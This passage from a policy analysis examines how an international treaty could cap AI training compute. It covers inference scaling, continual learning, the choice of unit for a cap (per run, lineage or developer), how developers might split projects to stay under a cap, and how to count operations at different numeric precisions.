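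The arithmetic for parallel attempts is simple. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, and a 99.5% chance in 50.

When a model makes several attempts at a task, a person or program still has to recognise the right answer. A program can do this for computer code with tests, but not for a business plan. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analysed a simplified mathematical model in which a judge picks the best of several answers. In that model, extra attempts were worth more than extra training when the judge was good and the task fairly easy, but their advantage shrank as the task became harder.

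More attempts also don't help on problems that the model never solves. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a test on 20% of attempts and never solves the other half. Ten attempts at each problem would solve about 45% of them, and no number of attempts would solve more than half. Applying the formula to the model's average success rate of 10% would give 65%. To avoid this overestimate, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) allow for the spread in difficulty in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*.

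Longer reasoning did little for earlier language models. Reinforcement learning made models much better at using extra inference compute, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The benefit of inference compute therefore depends partly on training that would already count against a cap.

### Exchange rates between inference and training

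Several researchers have estimated how much training compute a developer can save by using more inference. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at about a hundredfold for 100 to 1,000 times more inference, after which most capabilities stop improving. Mathematics and code continue to improve for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

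effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

| Estimate | Extra inference | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and code | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| Ord, range from earlier studies | 10 times | 3 to 10 times |
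| Ord, rule of thumb | 10,000 times | About 630 times |

On this basis, Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more inference. The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since both draw on the same 2023 analysis. They are also averages, and Ord expects the largest gains on tasks with checkable answers and tasks that take people a long time. Ord also notes that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more compute does not help. But developers have been raising the plateau. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

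More recent results also suggest that extra inference can replace some training, but they do not give a new exchange rate between the two. Goemans and colleagues cite a small open model, Qwen3-4B, that performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers had it repeatedly combine its own attempts. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. OpenAI and Google have not published the training compute of o3-mini or Gemini 3, so outsiders cannot calculate how much training the extra inference replaced.

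A related question for a cap is what kind of model a developer should train if it plans to make many attempts at each problem. Roberts and colleagues fixed the training compute and the inference compute per token, then varied the model's size. An inference budget of 1.4×10^11 FLOP, for example, covers one forward pass through a 70-billion-parameter model or ten through a 7-billion-parameter one. Small models trained on unusually large amounts of data did best, even after fine-tuning. The study tested 106 models with at most 901 million parameters on fairly simple tasks, so the result may not apply to the largest models.

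If it does, developers under a cap would plan for heavy inference from the start. The example project's base model already suits heavy inference because it trains on more than 2,000 tokens per parameter, whereas the usual guideline for getting the most from a training budget is 20.

### The critics' case against training counts

The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticised compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Ansari quotes her as calling the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted". She pointed to techniques that make a deployed model more capable without adding to its training compute. OpenAI released its first reasoning model shortly after the paper appeared, and reasoning models soon made her objection much more pressing.

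Epoch AI, in a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind policy writers, argued that a deployed model's abilities also depend on its inference budget and the software around it. OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without, though its training compute was the same. Longer reasoning also helped o1 score 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. By September 2026, *Beyond Training* described the idea that training compute determines capability as false for frontier models.

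This is a serious problem for a cap, whose purpose is to limit capability. But the critics have not shown that training no longer matters. Extra inference builds on what a model learned in training, and a developer with more compute for both will usually do better than one limited in either. Epoch itself expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models with the most compute. However, it defends compute only as a way to choose which models to examine, and a cap relies on compute much more heavily.

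Heavy inference, unlike heavy training, reduces the number of tasks the same chips can handle. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the chips can handle only 1% as many. A training cap would therefore still restrict how widely people could use the highest capabilities, even if it did not prevent a few intensive uses. That would help if the main danger were millions of AI systems working at once, but much less if one well-resourced group could do great harm with a single project.

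### Four ways to treat inference

A treaty could leave inference out of the count, add it to the training total, limit it separately, or convert it into an equivalent amount of training. To compare these options, suppose the example project's 7-billion-parameter model has 10 million users, who each request ten 1,000-token answers a day. Each answer takes 1.4×10^13 FLOP, so the daily total is 1.4×10^21 FLOP. If a researcher uses 10,000 times the normal inference on one hard question, that question takes 1.4×10^17 FLOP.

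A cap that excludes inference doesn't affect ordinary use, and the developer knows its total when training ends. *Beyond Training* compares three threshold regimes, none of which addresses inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, also leaves inference unrestricted, because limiting it would require more invasive controls. MIRI's argument depends on states stopping training before any model is dangerous merely to run. If they wait too long, they will have to control inference as well.

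Negotiators could lower the cap to allow for inference, but the reduction would have to be large. By Ord's rule, using 1,000 times more inference compute has about the same effect as using 126 times more training compute. To limit a model with that much inference to the capabilities of a 10^24 FLOP model with normal inference, negotiators would have to lower the cap to about 8×10^21 FLOP, which is below the level at which monitoring begins under MIRI's draft.

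Adding inference to the training total would work badly. Under the European Commission's rule, the example project's total is 8.82×10^23 FLOP, so 84 days of ordinary use would bring it to a cap of 10^24 and force the developer to withdraw the model. The researcher's question, by contrast, would add only 0.00001% of the cap. Total inference mostly reflects how many people use a model, not how capable it is when someone uses it intensively. For a model with published weights, nobody could calculate the total.

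Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes combining a hard cap on training with a separate limit on how fast an AI system can perform inference. Its appendixes give an example of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for inference. The same ratio under a training cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 250 of the chips from the earlier inspection example at 40% utilisation.

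Inspectors could check such a limit by counting the chips in each cluster, without knowing what users ask. Ten million ordinary users would need about a sixth of the limit, but a service with more than about 60 million would exceed it if all their conversations counted as one system. The researcher's question would use less compute than the limit allows in two seconds. A speed limit therefore restricts popular services long before it restricts intensive use of a small model. Aguirre's main aim is to prevent runaway superintelligence, for which the speed of a whole system may be more relevant. Ord adds that operators can easily spread inference across several sites, so a limit on each cluster might not restrict a large project for long.

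A limit on each task would address intensive use more directly. But a limit of 100 times the compute of an ordinary answer would stop the example model at 100,000 tokens, and some of Cursor's coding tasks already run to several times that length. Users could also get around the limit by dividing a task into parts, or by sending the same question from many accounts and comparing the answers. To prevent this, inspectors would have to monitor individual requests, which *Beyond Training* says would intrude on privacy much more than monitoring training runs. The paper found no method of monitoring inference that would be adequate against a capable state running the models itself.

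Pistillo and Villalobos recommend conversion. They take the inference compute expected of a model with a given training budget, measure how far actual use exceeds it, and add the equivalent training compute to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a normal level of about 10^11 FLOP per request. If the developer raises this to 10^15, they add two orders of magnitude to the training compute, and the model counts as 10^26. (They describe the increase in inference as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

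The normal level in this example, 10^11 FLOP, is too low to use in a treaty because a model of that size needs roughly that much compute to generate one token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would need about 1,000 times as much. Negotiators would need to define a normal answer for each kind of task and then agree on an exchange rate for each.

Even with a sensible definition, a model's legality would depend on its heaviest user. If one person ran the example model at 1,000 times its normal inference, a hundredfold conversion would raise its total to 8.8×10^25 FLOP, or 88 times the cap. The developer could not foresee this use during training or prevent it after publishing the weights. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves doubt that regulators could apply conversion to mathematics and code, because heavy inference could bring so many small models within its scope.

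Ord suggests a simpler conversion that works at the time of training, which is to set a lower threshold for models whose post-training enables them to benefit from heavy inference. His example is 10^24 FLOP for these models and 10^26 for others. Under a cap of 10^24, the same hundredfold reduction would limit these models to 10^22. Since leading developers now train most of their models to reason, the lower figure would in practice become the main cap.

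| Treatment | Effect on ordinary use | Can the developer know its position when training ends? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave inference out | None | Yes |
| Add it to the training total | A popular model exceeds the cap within months | No |
| Limit it per cluster | Restricts the size of a service | Yes, from the number of chips |
| Limit it per task | Stops long tasks and requires monitoring of requests | No |
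| Convert it into training compute | One heavy user can put a model over the cap | Only if the treaty assumes a fixed multiplier |

The best counting rule is probably to exclude inference, except where a model's outputs go into training, as rollouts do. The treaty would then need another way to find out what models can do with heavy inference. Goemans and colleagues say that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. The treaty's technical body could test models near the cap this way. Running the example model on 10,000 questions at 1,000 times its normal inference would take 1.4×10^20 FLOP, a tiny fraction of its training compute. Such tests would come too late to prevent the tested model from being trained, but they could show that the cap for new models was too high.

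### Models that continue to learn

The usual distinction between training and inference depends on a developer finishing a model before releasing it. Continual learning would end that separation because the model would keep learning during use, usually through changes to its weights. Goemans and colleagues explain that most current language models are largely static because of catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new tasks makes a model worse at old ones.

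Some developers already update released models very often. Cursor's coding model, Composer, learns from its interactions with real users, and Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a process that produces a new checkpoint every five hours, or about 1,750 a year at that rate. These are separate updates rather than changes during each conversation, but they are enough to cause difficulties for a cap.

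Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 8×10^23 FLOP and updates it every night with another 10^21 FLOP. That is enough to train a model the size of the one in the example on about 24 billion tokens a night. After 200 nights, the training compute totals 10^24 FLOP. Whether the developer must then stop depends on the rule.

| Rule | What it counts | When updates must stop |
|---|---|---|
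| Recital 111, if "deployment" means first release | Nothing after release | Never |
| European Commission's life-cycle approach | All later training by the provider | After 200 nights |
| MIRI draft, if all updates form one run | Updates, against a post-training limit of 10^23 | After 100 nights |
| MIRI draft, if each update is a separate run | Each night's 10^21 on its own | Never |

Recital 111 of the AI Act counts work done "prior to deployment", which seems to exclude later updates. But the European Commission treats the provider's later work as part of the same model's life cycle, so a provider below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute after release. The recital is compatible with the Commission's position if "deployment" refers to each new version, since all earlier updates were made before the latest version went into use. A treaty should state explicitly that "deployment"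 has this meaning.

Each update is clearly training under MIRI's draft, but it is unclear whether 200 updates count as one training run or 200. If they count separately, each falls well below the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and the developer does not even have to report them.

The life-cycle approach covers only work by the provider or on its behalf. If another company updated the model, that company would not become responsible under the Commission's one-third test until after 267 nights, so the model could be above the cap for more than two months before then.

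Counting all updates would be simple and hard to evade, but it would probably overstate how much some models had improved. A nightly update may replace old facts with new ones, or restore skills that earlier updates damaged. A model that reached 10^24 FLOP through 200 small updates could well be less capable than one trained with the same compute in a single planned run. But inspectors have no reliable way to separate maintenance from improvement, and a developer could describe almost any training as maintenance.

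A developer that reached the cap could go back to the original version of its model and train it on the most useful quarter of the 4.8 trillion tokens from the updates. This would take 5×10^22 FLOP and bring the new version's total to 8.5×10^23, leaving room for another 150 nights of updates. The new version would not include the weights from the abandoned updates, so a rule that excludes discarded branches would not count the compute used to train them. That seems acceptable, because the model in use would never contain more than 10^24 FLOP of training.

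Safety is another reason to keep some allowance for updates. Goemans and colleagues warn that a continually learning model could lose its safety training by accident, or that malicious users could feed it harmful data. A developer with no compute left under the cap could not legally train the model to correct either problem. The small reserve for safety training proposed earlier would help, and 0.1% of the cap would cover one full nightly update.

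### Learning from customers' conversations

Cursor's method also makes it harder to leave inference out of the total. When Composer answers a customer and Cursor later trains on the exchange, the computation that produced the answer is both inference and a training rollout. A treaty that counts rollouts but not inference would therefore need a rule for computation that is both.

In the example, customers generate 100 billion tokens a day, and the developer trains the model on 24 billion of them each night. If only the training step counts, it adds 10^21 FLOP a night, and the model reaches the cap after 200 nights. If generating the selected conversations also counts, the model reaches the cap after 150 nights. If generating every customer conversation counts, as rejected rollouts do under the Commission's likely approach, it reaches the cap after 83 nights.

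The Commission's reason for counting discarded samples does not apply to most customer conversations, which would have happened anyway. A treaty could count only the conversations that the developer's system scored or learned from. Developers would gain little by disguising ordinary rollouts as customer service, perhaps by giving a subsidiary free access, because any rollout used in training would count no matter who requested it.

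### Personal copies and stored memories

Continual learning could also produce many different models from one release. Suppose a million users each have their own copy of the example model, and each copy trains on 10,000 tokens of its user's data every night. One copy's nightly update takes 4.2×10^14 FLOP, so after a year it has added less than a millionth of its original training compute. All the copies together use 4.2×10^20 FLOP a night. If the treaty counted their compute together, the million copies would reach the cap after about 16 months, and 10 million would reach it in 48 days.

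Adding the copies' training compute together makes little sense while the copies remain separate, because no copy benefits from the others' training. Each copy's total should include the compute used to train the shared original and the compute used for its own updates. If the developer averages the copies' weights every night and sends the result back to everyone, the rule for merged models should apply, because the averaged model draws on all the updates. That rule counts the original's compute once and adds the compute from every copy's separate training. Inspectors would not need to examine a million personal devices if the treaty required the developer to log which updates it combined.

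Some systems retain information from earlier conversations without changing any weights, by saving notes and adding the relevant ones to the model's prompt. MIRI's draft does not count this as training, and it separately excludes prompting from the methods it restricts. Processing the notes is ordinary inference. For the example model, processing 10,000 tokens of notes before each answer takes 1.4×10^14 FLOP, ten times as much as generating the answer.

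A well-organised memory could make a model much more useful, particularly on long projects, and a treaty that excluded memory would not account for this improvement. Counting the compute used to read stored notes would not measure it either, because useless notes take as much compute to read as good notes of the same length. It is therefore reasonable to exclude stored text as long as it remains text. If the developer later trains a model on the notes, that training should count. Training a small add-on network to hold the memories should also count, even if the main model is frozen, because the add-on has its own weights and changes how the whole system behaves.

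## Per run, per lineage, per developer or per year: the unit of the cap and split runs

Even if governments agree on which operations count, they still have to decide what a limit of 10^24 FLOP applies to. It could be a single training run, a model together with its ancestors, everything a developer trains, or the training done in a year. If they choose badly, a developer can build a prohibited model in parts that each comply.

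### Four units and one example

A per-run cap limits the compute used in each continuous stretch of training. It is meant to prevent a single large jump in capability, and it is the easiest cap to apply in advance because developers plan one run at a time.

A lineage cap limits the combined training compute of a model and every model it was made from, so that developers cannot reach a prohibited total in steps. The total can include only the compute used to train the weights or, as in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, every computation that could have affected the model.

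A developer cap limits all the training that one organisation does, whether or not its models are related, and so covers the experiments that improve its next model. A yearly cap slows progress instead of stopping it at a fixed point. It also needs a second unit, normally the developer, because someone has to be responsible for the total.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9×10^23 FLOP and then continues training it in three more runs of the same size, for a total of four runs over two years. A second developer uses the same compute on the same schedule to train four unrelated models.

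| Unit, with a limit of 10^24 FLOP | Four successive runs | Four unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 9×10^23 each: complies | 9×10^23 each: complies |
| Lineage | 3.6×10^24: over the limit from the second run | 9×10^23 each: complies |
| Developer, all years | 3.6×10^24: over | 3.6×10^24: over |
| Developer, per year | 1.8×10^24: over | 1.8×10^24: over |

Only the lineage cap distinguishes one model trained with 3.6×10^24 FLOP from four models trained with 0.9×10^24 each. If the treaty aims to limit what models can do, this distinction is the one that matters. A developer cap of 10^24 would stop a company from training even two of the smaller models, so negotiators would probably set it higher. Under a yearly cap of 2×10^24, the developer of the single model could keep adding 1.8×10^24 to it every year.

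A stricter yearly cap would only delay this. At 10^24 FLOP a year, the developer could make one run of 9×10^23 FLOP each year and reach a total of 3.6×10^24 in the fourth. The treaty would also have to define the year. Each run would take about 26 days on 1,000 of the chips from the earlier inspection example, so if the cap applied to calendar years, a developer could make one run in December and the next in January. A rolling count of the previous 12 months would prevent that.

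A per-run cap has a similar difficulty, because someone has to decide when a run ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that training runs routinely fail partway and restart from an earlier checkpoint. If a run of 1.5×10^24 FLOP fails at 7×10^23 and the restart counts as a new run, the first part and the remaining 8×10^23 each comply with the cap, even though the full run would have exceeded it.

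### MIRI's draft limits each run separately

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, limits each training run to 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training. None of its articles adds successive runs together. The limits also applied to each run alone in an earlier version, published online as *Article IV*.

The draft would probably still prohibit the four-run chain, because the second, third and fourth runs would count as post-training and each would use nine times the post-training limit. A developer could contest this, since the lower limit is meant for models created before the agreement, according to the drafters' notes. If the lower limit applied only to those models, each run would have its own limit of 10^24 and the whole chain would comply.

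A developer could avoid the argument by taking smaller steps. After a first run of 9×10^23 FLOP, it could make 30 post-training runs of 9×10^22 each and reach the same 3.6×10^24 without exceeding either limit. Inspectors could intervene, since each run is above the monitoring threshold of 10^22 and needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. (In the earlier version, a run counted as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days, unless it asked for more time.) But the draft does not specify a cumulative total at which inspectors should refuse approval.

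In its own explanation of the thresholds, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes people post-training older models "up to" the post-training threshold, which sounds more like one cumulative allowance for each model. The treaty could adopt this meaning by saying that runs count together when one starts from the weights of another. Developers would then have to report the starting model and its total FLOP so far. The draft requires them to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the run's FLOP, though the treaty's technical body can ask for more.

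### Dividing a project

Developers often divide projects for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips or a partner's expertise, so the rules for adding the parts together should work without assuming bad faith. The table shows whether a cap based on each unit would cover the combined total.

| How the project is divided | Per run | Per lineage | Per developer and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive runs | No | Yes | Only if the runs are close together |
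| Parallel branches, later merged | No | Yes, once merged | Yes, if trained in the same year |
| Affiliated companies | No | Yes | Only with a common-control test |
| Partners in several countries | Only if their work forms one run | Yes | Only with a joint-project clause |
| Open release of a half-trained model | No | Yes, unless open models are exempt | Not if someone else continues the training |

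A lineage cap works best because it counts a model's training compute regardless of who trained it or when. It directly covers successive runs, including the continued training that Pistillo and Villalobos warned about. After the first run in the example, the developer could add only another 10^23 FLOP before having to start a new model.

The drawback of a per-lineage cap is that each model needs a record for as long as anyone trains it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025. They extrapolated from a period without a cap, so the forecast does not apply to a world with a treaty. But their data cover only notable models, and a register that began at 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP would probably be much longer. Most fine-tuned versions would add very little compute, but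 someone would still have to state each version's inherited total correctly.

Parallel branches can each comply with a lineage cap and then violate it when they are merged. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6×10^23 FLOP and then trains four branches from it with 3×10^23 each. Every branch has a lineage total of 9×10^23 and complies. If the developer averages the four branches, the merged model has a total of 1.8×10^24, counting the shared base once, and exceeds the cap. Merging takes so little compute that inspectors watching the chips would not notice it.

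A treaty could require developers to declare planned merges before training the branches, and count the branches together from then on. Developers that normally decide later which branches to combine would have to reserve compute for merges that might never happen, or give up the option of merging.

### Affiliated companies and partners

Dividing a project among subsidiaries doesn't change a model's lineage total, but it could get around a per-developer cap. Four companies with the same owner could each do one run of 9×10^23 FLOP, and none would exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

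Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to look past corporate boundaries. Courts sometimes hold owners responsible for a company's obligations (known as piercing the corporate veil) or pool related companies' assets in bankruptcy. Labour law can treat several companies as one enterprise, and banking regulators ask whether companies are under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be particularly obvious in AI, because only about five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

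That expectation suits their proposal better than it suits a cap of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI estimates that a run of that size costs around a million dollars, which many companies and universities could afford. A common-control test also works poorly where the state owns or directs much of the industry. Counting all state-controlled companies as one developer would make them share a single allowance, while counting each separately would let the government obtain more allowances by founding more companies.

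Partnerships between independent organisations need a different rule. Casper and colleagues' definition of a developer can include several legal entities in formal partnership. Suppose laboratories in three countries each contribute 4×10^23 FLOP to one model, for a lineage total of 1.2×10^24. Under a developer cap of 10^24, all three comply if the joint-project clause assigns each laboratory only its own share, but all three exceed the cap if it assigns each the whole project's compute.

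Counting the full run against every participant's allowance closes the gap but can be harsh on small contributors. A university that contributed 1% of the compute would use up its entire allowance, so it might avoid ordinary scientific cooperation. Negotiators could exempt small contributors, but a project could then recruit many exempt participants.

A clause based on formal partnership also depends on proof of an agreement. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed standards would have to cover crowdsourced projects and federated training, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own machines and combine the updates. Under MIRI's draft, when companies spread banned research over several countries, each state must prevent the part in its own jurisdiction. For example, a company might hire someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. The draft has no similar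 clause for adding up compute.

### Releasing a half-trained model

Casper and colleagues' exemption for free, open models does not cover a developer's own releases from the previous six months or so. In the four-run example, each run takes 26 days on 1,000 chips, so the developer could finish all four in less than two years, even with waits of just over six months between them. If it published the model after each run, it could declare only 9×10^23 FLOP for a final model trained with a total of 3.6×10^24 FLOP.

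A longer waiting period would help only when the same developer continues the training. Casper and colleagues note that their definition stops companies from passing work to one another through published weights if they have a contract to do so. An unconnected company could still continue the training from those weights and count only the compute it used itself.

A lineage cap with no exemption for open weights closes both gaps, but it mainly burdens people who had no part in the original training. Someone who downloads a model trained with 9×10^23 FLOP could add only 10^23 FLOP, and would have to rely on the publisher's stated total.

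### A general rule against avoidance

Because negotiators cannot foresee every way of dividing a project, they might add a general anti-avoidance clause that counts separate runs as one if the developer split the training mainly to stay below the cap. MIRI's draft restricts research into ways of evading the compute limits and forbids governments to disperse or reassign chips to escape monitoring. Neither rule clearly covers a developer that uses well-known methods to divide its training into smaller runs.

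A general clause would cover that developer, but inspectors would have to establish the developer's purpose. An honest developer might also be unable to prove that it paused a run because it was short of chips. The treaty would also need a body to decide such cases. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, so either could apparently block a finding against its own developers.

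A fixed presumption would be more predictable. For example, companies that share staff, chips or unpublished weights could count as one project unless they show that their work is separate. Some independent companies would have to produce evidence they would rather keep private, but they would know in advance what evidence to save.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and make the developer the main target of AI regulation, an approach known as entity-based regulation. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Meeting this threshold triggers legal duties, which could range from disclosure to supervision like that of nuclear power plants.

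Ball and Ramakrishnan favor regulating developers rather than models, partly because models are hard to tell apart. Developers fine-tune existing models, combine them and build software around them, so a law based on models has to specify when a changed model becomes a new one. A law based on developers can instead require regular reports on whatever a company is training or using. Suppose a large model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model with much less compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the new model should count as above the threshold because of where its design came from, a question the law doesn't have to settle if the duties apply to the company.

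Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from theft, or run dozens of small models together on a task that none could manage alone. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it is sold. They add that a company's spending changes more slowly than its technology and is easier for officials without technical training to follow.

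But spending is a poor measure of danger. A 10^24 FLOP training run costs about a million dollars, so a company could do almost 1,000 of them a year before reaching the $1 billion trigger. Lowering the trigger to catch a single run would bring in many small organisations and lose one of the approach's main advantages. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the approach would miss smaller developers if dangerous capabilities became widespread, and say they don't have a very good answer for that. They still think the largest developers would need their own rules.

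Per-developer totals also change when companies merge or split. If two developers that have each used 9×10^23 FLOP in a year merge, their combined total is 1.8×10^24 FLOP, although neither has trained anything new. If a team leaves with a model's weights and starts another company, the new company's total begins at zero, although the model keeps its capabilities. A treaty could require the old total to follow the weights, but a lineage count already does this.

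A developer cap also doesn't limit how much of a developer's allowance goes into one model. Suppose negotiators allow each developer 10^25 FLOP a year, so that companies can run experiments and maintain several products. A developer could put nearly all of it into a single model, using almost ten times what a lineage cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow.

Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers might prefer to regulate developers or "model families", because versions of the same base model often differ only slightly. This would reduce paperwork, but under a cap it would overcount compute. If a base model took 6×10^23 FLOP to train and ten versions each added 5×10^22, the family total would be 1.1×10^24, although no single version took more than 6.5×10^23.

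A developer's yearly total could be useful alongside a lineage cap. It includes experiments, abandoned branches and shared reward models without requiring anyone to assign them to particular models. Inspectors can also compare it with the chip-hours in a building. The 1.8×10^24 FLOP a year in the four-run example is what about 140 of the example's chips would perform running continuously. Exceeding the yearly total could lead to an audit, but a model's legality would depend on the lineage total.

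Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a mixed design, in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP brings all of a developer's risky activities under regulation. A treaty could use a lower trigger, perhaps a lineage total above 5×10^23 FLOP for any model. In the four-run example, inspectors would start examining the developer's whole programme during the first run. When the developer applied to make the second run, the inspectors would already have a record of the 9×10^23 FLOP used to train the starting weights.

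## Counting operations: number precision, sparsity and chip utilisation

A training-compute cap limits the number of operations, whether it applies to a run, a lineage or a developer. Two engineers counting in good faith can get totals for the same run that differ by a factor of two.

The word "operation" needs a definition. AI chips usually multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum in a single step. Cadence, a chip-design company, notes in a post that this step can count as one operation or two. It counts as two in the formula 6PD, and a treaty should state the same. The treaty should also cover integer arithmetic, or a developer could argue that training with whole numbers involves no floating-point operations.

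### Number formats and chip speed

Computers store each number as a fixed-length string of bits. A 32-bit number can take about 4 billion different values, a 16-bit number about 65,000, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they take up less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip can fetch and multiply more of them each second. Erben and colleagues say that halving a number's length usually doubles the speed. NVIDIA's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second (990 TFLOP/s) in 16-bit and about twice that in 8-bit. The gain is sometimes larger. The newer GB300 chip's 4-bit peak is three times its 8-bit peak, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), a report on a family of language models.

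Developers normally mix formats. They use lower-precision numbers for the large multiplications that make up most of the computation in training, but keep the weights in 16 or 32 bits so that rounding does not erase small adjustments.

### Three rules for precision

The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* recommends the same, on the grounds that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. Erben and colleagues agree, noting that a model trained with 32-bit operations performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

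*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one operation. A 32-bit operation would presumably count as two, although the draft does not give the conversion.

United States export controls weight operations by their length. They rate chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP):

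TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. An H100's MacTOPS in 16-bit is 495, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), officials review a chip's export to China case by case if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below a set limit. TPP measures speed, but a treaty could weight a total number of operations by bit length in the same way, counting an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one.

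Suppose a developer runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% of their peak speed. In 16-bit, the chips perform:

1,000 × 990×10^12 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.03×10^24 FLOP

The table also shows 8-bit training at twice the speed and 32-bit training at half the speed, with the same utilisation.

| Format | Operations performed | Commission | MIRI draft | Weighted by bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.1×10^23 | 5.1×10^23 | 1.03×10^24 | 1.03×10^24 |
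| 16-bit | 1.03×10^24 | 1.03×10^24 | 1.03×10^24 | 1.03×10^24 |
| 8-bit | 2.05×10^24 | 2.05×10^24 | 2.05×10^24 | 1.03×10^24 |

The weighted total is the same in every row, because the chip slows down in proportion to the length of the numbers. Inspectors could therefore convert chip-hours into a total without knowing which format the developer used. But a developer could perform twice as many operations under the cap by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, and four times as many by switching to 4-bit. Whether that matters depends on how much a model learns from less precise arithmetic.

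### How well models train at 8 and 4 bits

Training in 8-bit rather than 16-bit precision now lowers a model's quality very little. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a low-budget language model, trained models of five sizes in both formats, and the 8-bit versions had a loss only 0.003 to 0.004 higher.

Results for 4-bit training are nearly as good. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes corrections that reduced the gap from 0.94% to 0.59% for a small model. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best features of earlier methods and tested the combination on much longer runs. The largest example is the 550-billion-parameter model in NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). NVIDIA continued training from three intermediate checkpoints in 16-bit and compared the results with the main run.

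| Source | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss above 16-bit training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* | 1.3 billion | 60 billion | 0.59% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% on average |

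Differences this small may not affect what a model can do. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA switched a model from 4-bit to 8-bit precision late in training. Its loss improved, but its scores on practical tasks did not.

None of this shows that developers can train a large model entirely in 4-bit. The developers of Nemotron 3 Ultra kept the last 15% of the network and several other parts at higher precision. When Agrusa and colleagues used 4-bit for every layer of their 8-billion-parameter model, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. Most of the evidence from long training runs comes from NVIDIA, which sells chips designed for 4-bit training.

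Even so, the results count heavily against weighting by bits. In *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), a study using Huawei chips, about three quarters of the active weights in one model used 4-bit arithmetic. With that mix, a weighted cap of 10^24 would allow about 2.3×10^24 operations. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a developer could make up a loss gap of 0.4% with about 8% more compute, and a gap of 1.2% with about 27% more. The 2.3×10^24 operations would therefore be worth between 1.8 and 2.1×10^24 in 16-bit, roughly double the cap. (The Huawei chips only simulated 4-bit arithmetic using 16-bit operations, so a weighted rule would also have to specify which format counts in such cases.)

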